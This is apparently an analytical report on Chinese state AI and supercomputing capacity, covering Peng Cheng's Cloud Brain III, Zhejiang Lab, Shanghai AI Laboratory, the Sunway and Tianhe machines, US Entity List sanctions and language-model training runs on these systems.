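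It is also hard to judge how new the architecture is. Nearly every Chinese computing company showed a supernode at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to 杨. Huawei's Ascend 950 version joined 1,024 chips. An executive from the chip designer Moore Threads compared getting chips to work together to teaching 256 good musicians to play as an orchestra.

The further design details in some news reports concern the storage. 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), for example, states that Cloud Brain III pioneered a way of expanding in two directions, controls 512 nodes in one cluster and moves more than 100 terabytes per second. A reader could easily mistake the 512 nodes for a supernode of 512 accelerators, but 科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) gives the same numbers in an account of how data reaches the disks, and Huawei (2026) describes its OceanStor A800 storage product in very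 similar terms.

The storage design is fairly well documented. Conventional storage systems pass data through a controller's main processor to reach the disk, which can create a bottleneck. The A800 instead uses a specialized chip, called a data processing unit, to send data straight to solid-state drives, while the instructions that manage the data take a separate path. 科技日报 reports a throughput of up to 500 gigabytes per second for a single storage enclosure, so a total of 100 terabytes per second would take about 200 enclosures.

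### The IO500 result

On June 24, 2026, Cloud Brain III ranked first in the IO500 using this storage, with a score of 603,334.58, which Huawei reports is 2.8 times the previous record. In the test, 664 compute nodes ran 79,680 processes that read, wrote and managed files at the same time.

The IO500 measures bandwidth, the amount of data a system can read or write per second, and how well the system handles metadata, the records of each file's name, size and location. The system must update these records whenever a program creates or deletes a file. VI4IO, the group behind the benchmark, divides both measures into easy tests with well-organized access and hard ones with awkward access, and adds a file search. In one hard test, each process deletes files that a process on a different node created. According to LLNL, a US national laboratory, the search goes through all the files to find those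 of exactly 3,901 bytes with "01" in their names.

The final score is the geometric mean of the bandwidth, in gibibytes per second, and the metadata speed, in thousands of operations per second. For Cloud Brain III this is

√(8,291.11 × 43,903,983.64) ≈ 603,335.

Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a system with four times the metadata speed gets twice the score without moving data any faster. For this reason, Lockwood advises against putting much weight on the combined score, and adds that competitors have sacrificed bandwidth to raise their scores.

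The bandwidth, about 8.9 terabytes per second, is more informative for AI training. It is an average over easy and hard tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the advertised 100. Training software regularly saves the model's state so that a run can resume after a chip fails. At 8.9 terabytes per second, saving the 14 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take under two seconds. This speed is an advantage on a machine with over 10,000 chips, where failures are frequent. Reading the training text is rarely a problem for modern storage systems. The 1.5 trillion tokens used to train PengCheng Mind take up only six terabytes when stored at four bytes each.

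The test also gives some indication of how much of the machine existed in June. If the 664 nodes were Ascend servers with eight 910Cs each, they contained 5,312 chips, which would provide roughly 4,000 PFLOPS. But Huawei doesn't specify what was in the nodes, and a storage test doesn't need to use every node in the machine.

Cloud Brain III led the IO500's Full and Research lists. A separate Production list covers storage in regular service, and the Chinese server maker Sugon (2026) announced first place on it. Cloud Brain III's place on the Research list fits a machine that was still four months from trial operation. Its computing power cannot be checked against the TOP500. LineShine was the only big new Chinese system in that ranking in 2026, according to TOP500 (2026), and Ascend chips are poorly suited to the ranking's FP64 test.

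### What it is for and who can use it

The machine's stated purposes include both general AI and science. 第一财经 mentions research on neural networks with a trillion parameters. 睿思网 adds the training of Chinese large models and research on a dedicated network for AI in science, while 科技日报 lists AI research, supercomputing and the analysis of large datasets. Training general-purpose models is therefore an official use of the machine, but "supporting research" on trillion-parameter models does not require producing one that competes with the best commercial models. A research group can study how to split such a model across chips, for example, without training it to completion.

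Reports on the trial do not name any users, so the best guide to who they will be is the laboratory's earlier practice. The laboratory opens 70 percent of Cloud Brain II's time to outsiders, and a facility on the national infrastructure list would normally be shared as well. If the laboratory shares Cloud Brain III in the same proportion, it would keep about 3,000 of the present 10,000 PFLOPS for itself, or 4,800 once the machine is complete. Even 3,000 PFLOPS is nearly three times Cloud Brain II's total capacity.

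The cost is also unclear. Shenzhen's project list contains names and owners but no budgets. It lists the buildings as a separate project, so a figure for either project would not cover the whole facility.

None of these reports mentions a model trained on Cloud Brain III. That is not surprising, since the trial began less than two months before early December 2026, and operators usually spend the first months of a trial finding faulty parts and adapting software. The machine is still fast enough to have finished a substantial computation in that time. At 30 percent utilization, 10,000 PFLOPS could repeat the computation behind PengCheng Mind in about a week.

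### China Computing Net

Cloud Brain III is also meant to become a core node of China Computing Net, alongside the current hub, Cloud Brain II. The network is intended to let users submit jobs without having to choose which city runs them. "Network intelligence" in the facility's official name reflects this second role.

Being connected can mean different things for the 40-odd clusters already on the network. The simplest form is a shared catalogue where users can see what is available. A more useful network also sends each job to a center with free machines, moves the data there and returns the results. In the most ambitious version, several centers would train one model together.

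Distance makes joint training difficult. A signal in optical fiber needs about 10 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Beijing, while chips within a cluster can reach each other in microseconds. Limited network capacity is a bigger problem. A model the size of PengCheng Mind produces about 400 gigabytes of adjustments at each training step, if each adjustment takes two bytes. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 32 seconds, and the chips would spend much of that time waiting. The servers in Cloud Brain II together have about a thousand times the network capacity of that link. Researchers have developed methods that exchange adjustments much less often, which makes long-distance training possible, but most developers of large models still prefer a single site or a few sites with very fast connections.

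Even sending whole jobs to other cities is harder than sending electricity. CAICT wrote in April 2026 that differences between chips, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand were increasingly holding back the industry. Electricity is the same from any power station, but a program tuned for Ascend chips may run slowly or not at all on another company's. Baidu's engineers had this problem when they moved ERNIE 3.0 Titan between Nvidia and Ascend hardware within a single project. China Computing Net has an advantage because many of the city centers copied Cloud Brain II's design and use the same family of chips.

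For now, the network can give a researcher in one city access to idle chips in another, but the laboratory cannot use the network's separate computers as one large machine. A training run that needs more than Cloud Brain III's 10,000 PFLOPS in one place will have to wait for the rest of the machine or run on another owner's cluster.

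## Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhejiang Lab has not given headline speeds for its ground-based clusters, whereas Peng Cheng Laboratory has given one for each of its computers. Zhejiang Lab's best-documented hardware is a group of satellites with the combined computing power of two or three H100s. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, has released a trillion-parameter model, but it is unclear whose chips the lab trains on.

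### Zhejiang Lab's clusters on the ground

Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020) reported that Zhejiang Lab started several large projects on "intelligent computing" in October 2020. The lab opened a research center for intelligent supercomputing in April 2021, according to CGTN's *Supercomputing lab uses quantum technology to predict weather* (2022). It calls its computing infrastructure a "digital reactor". *Data reactor meets fusion reactor* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes this infrastructure as several clusters with different hardware, some suited to scientific simulation and some to AI. An operating system called Alkaid schedules jobs across the clusters. It also comes with hundreds of ready-made software packages, so researchers in fields such as astronomy and genetics don't have to rewrite a program for each type of chip.

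Zhejiang Daily (2022) reported that the reactor's combined computing power "can reach" 10 EFLOPS. It is hard to believe that the lab owned that much. At FP16, 10 EFLOPS would have required about 39,000 Ascend 910 chips, more than nine times as many as Cloud Brain II has. At FP64, the reactor would have been about nine times as fast as that year's TOP500 leader. Two months earlier, 张旭's *天文大数据智能计算与服务平台* (2022), an astronomy presentation from the lab, had claimed only "exascale" power, which suggests a figure nearer one EFLOPS.

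The 10 EFLOPS is more likely the computing power that Alkaid could one day coordinate. The software was still in testing, and an engineer at the lab told CGTN that the team was developing standards for sharing computers among different supercomputing centers. The figure may therefore include other institutions' machines, as the total for Shenzhen's city platform does.

The "ten-thousand-card" cluster that the lab built in 203 days is better evidence of computing power it actually holds, but the chip model is unknown. Exactly 10,000 of the original Ascend 910s would equal about 2,600 H100s, and 10,000 910Cs would equal about 8,100. Hangzhou as a whole had 56 EFLOPS of AI computing power in April 2026, according to the city government's *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026). If that figure is also FP16, the lab's cluster would equal 5 to 14 percent of it.

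The lab's presentations, the Hangzhou government's news pages and the provincial newspaper's coverage don't identify the chips or give their number or the cost. The province's 10-billion-yuan allocation doesn't show the cost either, because it was not only for computing. The lab also builds scientific instruments, including a sensor for extremely weak forces and a laser system for carving tiny structures.

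One older machine, Darwin Mouse, does have a published chip count. The lab and Zhejiang University unveiled this "brain-like" computer in 2020 with 792 Darwin 2 chips and 120 million artificial neurons, according to *World's largest brain-like computer developed in Zhejiang* (2020). Brain-like chips generally pass short pulses between artificial neurons instead of multiplying large matrices, so the neuron count can't be converted into H100s, and the machine has no practical use for training a large language model.

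### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

On May 14, 2025, a Long March 2D rocket carried the first 12 satellites of Zhejiang Lab's Three-Body Computing Constellation into orbit. ADA Space, a Chinese satellite company, built the satellites and counts them as the first of its own "Star Compute" program, according to *全球首个太空计算星座升空* (2025), a newspaper report from Qingdao. Only two of the 12 are named after the lab, and several others are named after cities or companies, so the lab may not own them all.

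The satellites together perform 5,000 trillion operations per second, or 5 peta-operations per second (POPS). Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* (2025) gives 744 trillion for each satellite, but the Qingdao report gives that figure as the maximum for any one satellite. The Qingdao report fits the total better, since twelve satellites at 744 trillion would reach 8.9 POPS.

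The lab plans a total of 1,000 POPS when the constellation is complete, according to Xinhua's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). The number format is missing from these reports, but chipmakers normally use "operations" without "floating-point" for 8-bit whole numbers. At 8 bits, the conversion is

5 POPS ÷ 1.979 POPS per H100 ≈ 2.5 H100-equivalents in orbit now,

1,000 POPS ÷ 1.979 POPS per H100 ≈ 505 H100-equivalents when complete.

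*China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*, from February 2026, gives a much higher figure of 100 quintillion operations per second for the finished network of more than 1,000 satellites. That is 100 times the earlier target of 1,000 POPS and would require the computing power of about 50 H100s on each satellite. Fifty H100s would draw up to 35 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary satellite can supply. The figure is probably a translation error. Chinese uses *yi* (亿), or 100 million, as a unit for large numbers, so one quintillion, the earlier target, is a hundred *yi-yi*. A translator who took *yi-yi* to mean "quintillion" would get 100 quintillion.

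Zhejiang Lab's satellite launches are behind schedule. In May 2025 the lab expected to have more than 50 satellites in place by the end of that year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025). In July 2026 its published capacity was still that of the first 12 satellites. *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* reports that the lab now plans about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032.

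The purpose is to process satellite data in orbit. Li Chao, a chief engineer on the project, estimates that one remote-sensing satellite can produce 0.1 petabytes of data a day. Satellites can send data down only while they pass over a ground station, and Li says that users can effectively use less than 10 percent of the data. A satellite that detects a forest fire in its own images needs to send only a short alert with the location. Li told Science and Technology Daily that this could cut the delay from hours to minutes or even seconds.

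By February 2026, the lab had run 10 AI models in orbit and linked six of the satellites. An 8-billion-parameter model surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwest China in November 2025 and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. Another, on two satellites with X-ray detectors, classified gamma-ray bursts with 99 percent accuracy. The number of models had risen to 20 by July.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training one. At 30 percent utilization, the 12 satellites would need about 38 years to repeat the computation used to train PengCheng Mind, Peng Cheng's 2023 model. The complete constellation could in theory do it in about 70 days, but joint training is already difficult between cities and would be harder between a thousand moving satellites. The lab's design does not require such training because engineers can update the models in orbit remotely.

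### Zhejiang Lab's models for science

Zhejiang Lab develops what it calls a science foundation model, along with GeoGPT for the earth sciences and OneAstronomy for astronomy. Its center for earth and space science has about 220 full-time staff, according to a March 2026 presentation (Zhejiang Lab, 2026). The center argues that text is too narrow a basis for such models. It estimates that 75 percent of the information in geoscience consists of measurements, such as acoustic waves and magnetic fields, rather than text. Astronomers work with images, spectra and records of how a star's brightness changes. The center wants a model to learn directly from these data, with ordinary language serving mainly as its user interface.

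Wang Jian, the lab's director, made a similar case at the World AI Conference in July 2026, saying that the future lay in making scientific data central to AI models, not in building ever-bigger language models (Yicai Global, 2026). This is good evidence that Zhejiang Lab isn't trying to compete in frontier training. The lab may still need a lot of computing power, since scientific datasets can be enormous. Processing telescope data requires hundreds of PFLOPS, according to the 2022 astronomy presentation.

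The March 2026 presentation does not name the computers used to train Zhejiang Lab's models, and the lab's descriptions of its digital reactor don't mention renting capacity from Alibaba. The lab also has a large cluster of its own, so it has less need to rent than an institution without one. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and Alibaba helped found the lab, but these ties are not evidence that the lab trains its models there, though some use is possible.

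### Shanghai AI Laboratory's models

Shanghai AI Laboratory releases new large models every few months. Its *Intern Large Models* page lists general language models, models that also handle images, and specialized models for mathematics and science. The laboratory's largest recent release is Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with one trillion parameters, which it made freely available on February 4, 2026. The accompanying paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), describes training the model for more than 100 specialized tasks in fields such as chemistry and earth science.

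A trillion parameters sounds like five times PengCheng Mind, but the model needs much less computation per token. Intern-S1-Pro is sparse. It contains 512 "experts", or separate blocks of parameters, and uses only eight at a time, about 22 billion parameters in all, according to *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters in use. Each token therefore takes

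6 × 22 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations,

about a ninth of the figure for PengCheng Mind, which uses all its parameters for every token. The laboratory could train Intern-S1-Pro on nearly 14 trillion tokens, about nine times as much text, before matching PengCheng Mind's total.

The laboratory's later models are smaller, and at least two of them build on private companies' models. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a science model with 397 billion parameters. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* model page, a version with 35 billion parameters is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with further training. Zhao (2026) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that the laboratory's Atria Dawn Preview, from September 2026, has 744 billion parameters and builds on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

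Z.ai had already done the most compute-intensive part of Atria Dawn's training, the initial training on a huge body of text. The Shanghai team then trained the model as an "agent", a system that works through long tasks using software tools. The model attempted tasks in real computing environments, and automatic tests and other checks determined whether it succeeded. The team kept the attempts that passed its quality checks as training material. At 14 bytes per parameter, full training of the model needs more than 10 terabytes of memory, or at least 82 Ascend 910Cs before counting intermediate results. That minimum is far below the thousands of chips that developers use for initial training.

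The additional training was effective. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that the model had the highest score on five of 16 benchmarks. It also beat GLM 5.3, Z.ai's own later version, on nine of the 15 tests with scores for both. It did worse on software engineering. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming problems, it scored 59.6, slightly below GLM 5.3 and well below the 74.7 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These results show that a state laboratory can produce a competitive agent from a private company's model, but they provide little evidence about whether it could have trained that model itself.

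The Shanghai Innovation Institute has taken the same route with Nex-N2.5 Max, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and builds on a model from the private company DeepSeek. Private developers have released larger models than Shanghai AI Laboratory's. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026).

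### Which chips Shanghai uses

Public sources do not make clear which chips Shanghai AI Laboratory owns, rents or borrows. The best hint is in *Towards AI4S 2.0*, an announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, which says the model validated a complete technical chain from its architecture to an "independently developed domestic computing power base". This suggests that Chinese chips were used in some way. But the phrase could refer to the full training run, part of it or only running the finished model, and the "base" could belong to the laboratory, a cloud company or a city computing center. The training overview in *Atria Dawn* describes the tasks and checks but not the hardware.

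Atria Dawn Preview and Intern-S2 are both available on the National Supercomputing Internet. Zhao's article describes the state network's "AI community" as a website where developers can download the models and run them on their own computers, so the models' availability there does not show that the network trained them.

### Training without owning a computer

A laboratory without a large cluster of its own can rent chips from a cloud company, borrow time on a public machine, or start from a model that someone else has trained. Training a model with 22 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 million H100-hours at 30 percent utilization, or about a week on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the final run would cost about 3.4 million dollars. Failed runs and smaller experiments would add to the bill, possibly several times over,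 but a well-funded laboratory could still afford to rent the chips.

A developer can borrow computing power, as Baidu did when it trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain II. Building on an existing model takes less computing power than training a new one, and Chinese companies now release very large models for free.

Owning a computer lets a laboratory decide which jobs come first, keep sensitive data in-house, and avoid depending on a provider that may need the chips for its own models. But ownership doesn't guarantee that the laboratory will use the machine for one big model. PanGu-α, for example, lost half its chips. Peng Cheng has the best-documented computers of the three laboratories, but its largest known training run, PengCheng Mind, dates from 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no published cluster, has released several large models in 2026 alone.

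Any chips that Shanghai AI Laboratory rents or borrows should be counted in their owner's total. The laboratory's own holdings should be treated as unknown rather than zero. A list of state-owned chips may understate how much computing power state researchers can use.

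## The Sunway and Tianhe supercomputers and the AI models tried on them

The national supercomputing centers in Wuxi, Guangzhou and Tianjin have well-known computers, but almost nobody uses a language model that came from them. The reverse is true of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The centers' best-known machines belong to two families, Sunway and Tianhe. Sunway computers use processors designed by institutes in Wuxi and Shanghai, while the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha develops the Tianhe series. Engineers have run language models on both, but the published training runs are short, small or poorly documented.

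### The machines and their speeds

Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, led the TOP500 from June 2016 until June 2018. It has 40,960 SW26010 processors with 260 cores each. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2026) puts its FP64 peak at 125.4 PFLOPS and its measured Linpack speed at 93 PFLOPS.

Its successor, OceanLight, dates from 2021 and uses the SW26010-Pro, which has 390 cores. Most accounts assign the machine to the Wuxi center, though some place it in the port city of Qingdao. Each chip peaks at 13.824 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 55.296 trillion in FP16, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). The largest run in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), a simulation of a quantum computer, used 107,520 of them. For that many chips, the peaks are

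107,520 × 13.824 trillion ≈ 1,490 PFLOPS in FP64,

107,520 × 55.296 trillion ≈ 5,950 PFLOPS in FP16.

OceanLight is therefore equivalent to about 22,000 H100s for FP64 simulation but only about 6,000 for 16-bit AI work. The lower figure is still nearly six times Cloud Brain II's.

The Tianhe line began with American parts. Tianhe-1A in Tianjin used Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou used Intel processors and coprocessors. For Tianhe-2A, NUDT replaced the coprocessors with its own Matrix-2000 accelerator but kept Intel's main processors. The upgrade raised the peak speed to about 100 PFLOPS and the Linpack speed to 61.4 PFLOPS.

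The newer Tianhe machines use NUDT's MT-3000, which has 16 general-purpose cores and 1,536 accelerator cores on one chip, so they need no Intel processor. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, reports that Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes and an FP64 peak of 1.6 EFLOPS. It also lists each chip at 11.5 trillion operations per second, which for 110,000 chips comes to only 1.27 EFLOPS. A faster clock speed in the full machine might explain the difference.

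Tianhe-3's location is also unclear. Ma, Liu and Yang reported in *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT* (May 2023) that the Tianjin center was building its prototype. Lockwood's reference page *Tianhe-3* treats Tianhe-3 as the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou center unveiled in December 2023 and upgraded in 2025 without publishing technical details. The two centers may well have separate machines with the same chip.

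*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan et al., 2026) gives the MT-3000's FP16 speed as 32.4 trillion operations per second. But in its formulas, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation, whereas Nvidia counts them as two. By Nvidia's convention, the chip's peak is probably about 65 trillion. The table shows both possibilities for a machine with 110,000 chips.

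| Machine | Location | Main AI or simulation chip | FP64 peak | FP16 peak | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | Wuxi | SW26010 | 125 PFLOPS | — | TOP500 |
| OceanLight | Wuxi or Qingdao | SW26010-Pro | about 1,490 PFLOPS | about 5,950 PFLOPS | research papers |
| Tianhe-2A | Guangzhou | Matrix-2000 | about 100 PFLOPS | — | TOP500 |
| Tianhe-3 | Tianjin, Guangzhou or both | MT-3000 | 1,270 to 1,600 PFLOPS | about 3,600 or 7,100 PFLOPS | research papers |

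### After the TOP500

The centers never submitted OceanLight or Tianhe-3 to the TOP500, so the figures for both machines come mostly from papers by scientists who used them. No new leading Chinese machine entered the ranking until LineShine did in June 2026.

These papers are useful, but they report simulations and describe the computer only in passing. For example, the flame simulation paper gives OceanLight 102,400 nodes, while *Unfolding an Atomistic World* gives it 107,520, in line with the quantum simulation. A team may count only the nodes it could use, or leave out spares. The gap is too small to matter much in a comparison with AI clusters. The lack of a Linpack result matters more, because it leaves only a theoretical peak.

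The centers have not publicly explained why they stopped. The most likely reason is that they fear further American sanctions, since foreign regulators can learn from a high ranking which chips a center has and how many.

### The Entity List decisions

The first sanctions came in February 2015, when the US Commerce Department added NUDT and the centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that NUDT had used American processors, boards and coprocessors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the US government believed the machines served "nuclear explosive activities". Exporters now needed a license to supply the four institutions with anything covered by US export rules, including some foreign-made goods with American content, and the department would judge applications case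 by case.

The second round, in June 2019, targeted suppliers and was stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) names the server maker Sugon, three related chip companies, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which it describes as owned by a research institute of the Chinese military. It identifies Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's work on exascale computers, which reach one EFLOPS. The department would refuse licenses for the five additions by default. The rule also shows that the first round had not stopped NUDT from buying goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University.

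In April 2021, a rule in the Federal Register (2021) added the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou to the list, which then included all seven centers that had the national title at the start of that year. The rule also added three chip designers: Phytium in Tianjin, Sunway Microelectronics, and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. By then, the restrictions covered the computers' owners, their builders and the companies designing replacements for American chips.

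The sanctions made China's existing policy of self-reliance much harder to postpone. The Sunway project must have started before them, because TaihuLight topped the TOP500 only 16 months after the first sanctions decision, too soon for anyone to have designed a processor and built 40,000 of them into a working supercomputer. The effect on Tianhe is clearer. NUDT had chosen Intel parts for two generations, but after 2015 it moved to its own accelerator and then to a chip that replaced both the accelerator and the main processor.

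Neither Peng Cheng Laboratory nor Zhejiang Lab was among the supercomputing centers and suppliers that Washington added to the Entity List in 2015, 2019 and 2021. Peng Cheng is on the list, so another decision must have put it there. Zhejiang Lab could have been added later. Even if it wasn't, it could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, because the export controls of October 2022 apply to buyers throughout China.

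### BaGuaLu and the 174 trillion parameters

In April 2022, a team led by researchers from Tsinghua University presented BaGuaLu, software for training sparse models on almost all of OceanLight. It ran on 96,000 processors with more than 37 million cores. With a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, it sustained just over 1 EFLOPS in a mixture of 16-bit and longer formats. The processors have a combined FP16 peak of about 5.3 EFLOPS, so utilization was roughly 19 percent. The sustained speed was about equal to the theoretical peak of Cloud Brain II.

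The team also showed that BaGuaLu could handle a model with 174 trillion parameters, a number it compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, relaying a newspaper report, overstated this result by saying that scientists had trained such a model.

Showing that a model fits mainly tests the machine's memory and communication. At 14 bytes per parameter, 174 trillion parameters take up about 2.4 million gigabytes. The 96,000 nodes had 9.2 million gigabytes in total, which left space for intermediate results. The software then has to divide the model among the nodes, send each piece of text to the right experts and return the adjustments. A few training steps are enough to show that this works and to measure the speed. But after so few steps, the parameters are still close to their random starting values,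 and the model can't do anything useful.

DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter model would need about 3.5 quadrillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the size of PengCheng Mind's training data. Chinchilla is a dense model, and sparse models can be trained with fewer tokens per parameter, but even a hundredth of that total would be about 35 trillion tokens. No benchmark scores or writing samples from a fully trained version of the BaGuaLu model have appeared.

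The speed record is more informative than the parameter count. At 1 EFLOPS, OceanLight could have done the computation used to train PengCheng Mind in about three weeks, or Google's PaLM in about a month. In theory, a Chinese supercomputing center could therefore have carried out one of the largest training runs of 2022, though no team is known to have tried. It would have needed to sustain BaGuaLu's speed for weeks and give nearly the whole machine to one job, taking it away from scientific users.

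### Language models since BaGuaLu

An earlier project, *swCaffe* (2019), adapted Caffe, then a popular deep learning framework, to Sunway TaihuLight. More recent work has concentrated on models much smaller than BaGuaLu's. *SwFormer* (November 2025) describes training GPT-3-style models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the new Sunway machine.

The SW26010-Pro chip has six groups of cores, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. Programs can treat the groups as separate small computers, or combine them to get all 96 gigabytes for a larger model. Programmers had previously tuned AI calculations mostly for the separate groups. SwFormer splits the calculations into pieces that all six groups can share, which made training up to 1.27 times as fast. Reordering the pieces gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times. Gains of that size four years after the chip appeared suggest that its AI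 software was still immature.

The Tianjin center announced a language model, Tianhe Tianyuan, in May 2023. Ma and colleagues reported that it was trained on about 350 billion tokens, including Chinese novels, medical texts and legal documents. This is slightly more text than GPT-3 was trained on, but they didn't give the number of parameters, so nobody can calculate how much computation the training took. They also didn't name the computer. They wrote that the model relied on both "supercomputing and intelligent computing platforms", and the latter may have contained ordinary AI accelerators.

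The best measurements come from *RATrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at Beihang University. The group trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 on MT-3000 chips. With 64 chips, each containing four clusters of accelerator cores, the system processed 29,070 tokens per second. Eight Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, processed between 20,900 and 25,700 with three standard software packages. One A800 therefore matched the speed of roughly six to seven of the Tianhe chips, though Lu and colleagues offer the comparison only as a guide to scale.

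The system also scaled well, reaching 112,791 tokens per second with four times as many clusters, or 97 percent of a perfect fourfold gain. At six operations per parameter per token, this is about 4.7 PFLOPS, or 29 percent of the chips' peak by Nvidia's way of counting, which is respectable for a processor with so little AI software.

But the largest test used 256 chips, less than 0.25% of Tianhe-3's reported total. The longest run, of 1.028 billion tokens, was a check that the new software produced the same results as a simpler version. Meta had trained the original model on two trillion tokens, which would have taken nearly seven months at the study's top speed. The group also ran a 70-billion-parameter model, but on only 20 million tokens.

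In its inference study, the same group measured how fast MT-3000 chips could run trained models. Ten of the chips generated 975 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 584 for one A800. With 13 billion parameters and the same prompt length, the Tianhe chips were slower, at 301 tokens per second against 345. The group chose ten chips to match the A800's peak performance, but by Nvidia's way of counting they have about twice that peak. The A800 ran out of memory with a 70-billion-parameter model because the model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and a single A800 has 80, so the failure is little evidence of how the processors compare.

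### Why simulation is an easier fit

Part of the explanation is that the Sunway designers devoted much of OceanLight's chip to FP64 arithmetic. The chip is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, while an H100 is nearly fifteen times as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

Engineers most often give slow memory as the explanation, but it fits the MT-3000 better than the SW26010-Pro. The SW26010-Pro can read 307 billion bytes per second, about a sixth of an A800's 1,935 billion, but it also calculates much more slowly. To keep its 16-bit units busy, it must perform about 180 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 161 for the A800 and about 295 for the H100. Its memory is therefore not unusually slow relative to its computing speed. The MT-3000 reads 120 billion bytes per second and must perform about 540 operations per byte.

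These ratios are hard to reach because the cores have little fast memory next to them. Suppose a core multiplies two square blocks of numbers, each *n* numbers on a side. It performs 2*n*³ operations and reads 2*n*² numbers of two bytes each, so it performs *n*/2 operations per byte. To reach 180, *n* has to be 360, and each block then takes up about 260 kilobytes. Each of OceanLight's small cores has 256 kilobytes of local memory, which barely holds one block and leaves no room for the second or for the result. Each of TaihuLight's has 64 kilobytes. The programmer therefore has to use smaller blocks and pass them from core to core, so that many cores use each number before the chip discards it. GPUs also have small memories beside their cores, but an H100 backs them with a 50-megabyte cache that the hardware fills automatically.

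In Lu and colleagues' inference study, the best block sizes they found using only the memories inside the MT-3000's individual cores gave about 15 operations per byte for 32-bit matrix multiplication. The chip needed 135 to reach its peak speed, so it would have run at about 11 percent of peak. Lu and colleagues reached up to 70 percent of peak in FP16 by moving data through a six-megabyte memory that the cores share and writing the critical parts in low-level assembly code. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the new code alone raised output on 12 clusters from 0.07 to 2.47 tokens per second, and further changes raised it to 34.

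Large models are also too big for a single MT-3000 cluster, which has about 20 gigabytes of usable main memory and sends data to other clusters at only 3.7 gigabytes per second. Engineers usually split the calculations inside each layer among several GPUs, which must then exchange results many times per training step. On the Tianhe chips, this was about 20 percent slower than Lu and colleagues' method of giving each cluster whole layers. The chips ran out of memory when they saved all the intermediate results needed for training. Recalculating those results when needed made each step 36 percent longer, until the group moved this work into idle moments.

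OceanLight has a similar weakness in its network. Data can move freely within a group of 256 nodes, but the connections out of the group have only 48 units of capacity for every 256 inside. This ratio is less than 0.2, compared with 1.0 on Cloud Brain II, and it affects sparse models most.

A weather simulation avoids much of this traffic because each patch of atmosphere exchanges data mostly with its neighbors. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* describes such a simulation, which ran on 34 million Sunway cores and replaced some of the physics calculations with neural networks. AI can work well on these machines when it is a small part of a simulation.

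The memory problem also affects some simulations, which made TaihuLight difficult for many scientists to use. HPCG, a benchmark that imitates the irregular calculations common in engineering, ran at 0.371 PFLOPS on TaihuLight, or 0.3 percent of the machine's peak, according to Dongarra. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with much faster memory, reached 2.8 percent.

Scientists, however, can justify adapting their programs. A weather model stays in use for decades, so a team can spend a year rewriting it for one computer. The internal design of language models changes every few months, and each change can require new hand-written code that few people can write. *CodegenBench* (2026) includes 20 Sunway programming problems as a hard test for AI coding systems, partly because the machine's instructions have so little public documentation. A researcher with a GPU, by contrast, can download software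 that thousands of others have already tuned.

Developers in both groups now have other hardware for large models. *SW-IntraCC* describes communication software for a separate Sunway AI accelerator card, which has its own memory and data-transfer limits. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), named after the earlier project on OceanLight, runs on GPUs. It sustained 2.012 EFLOPS on 12,288 GPUs, twice the original's speed with about an eighth as many chips.

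## LineShine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen

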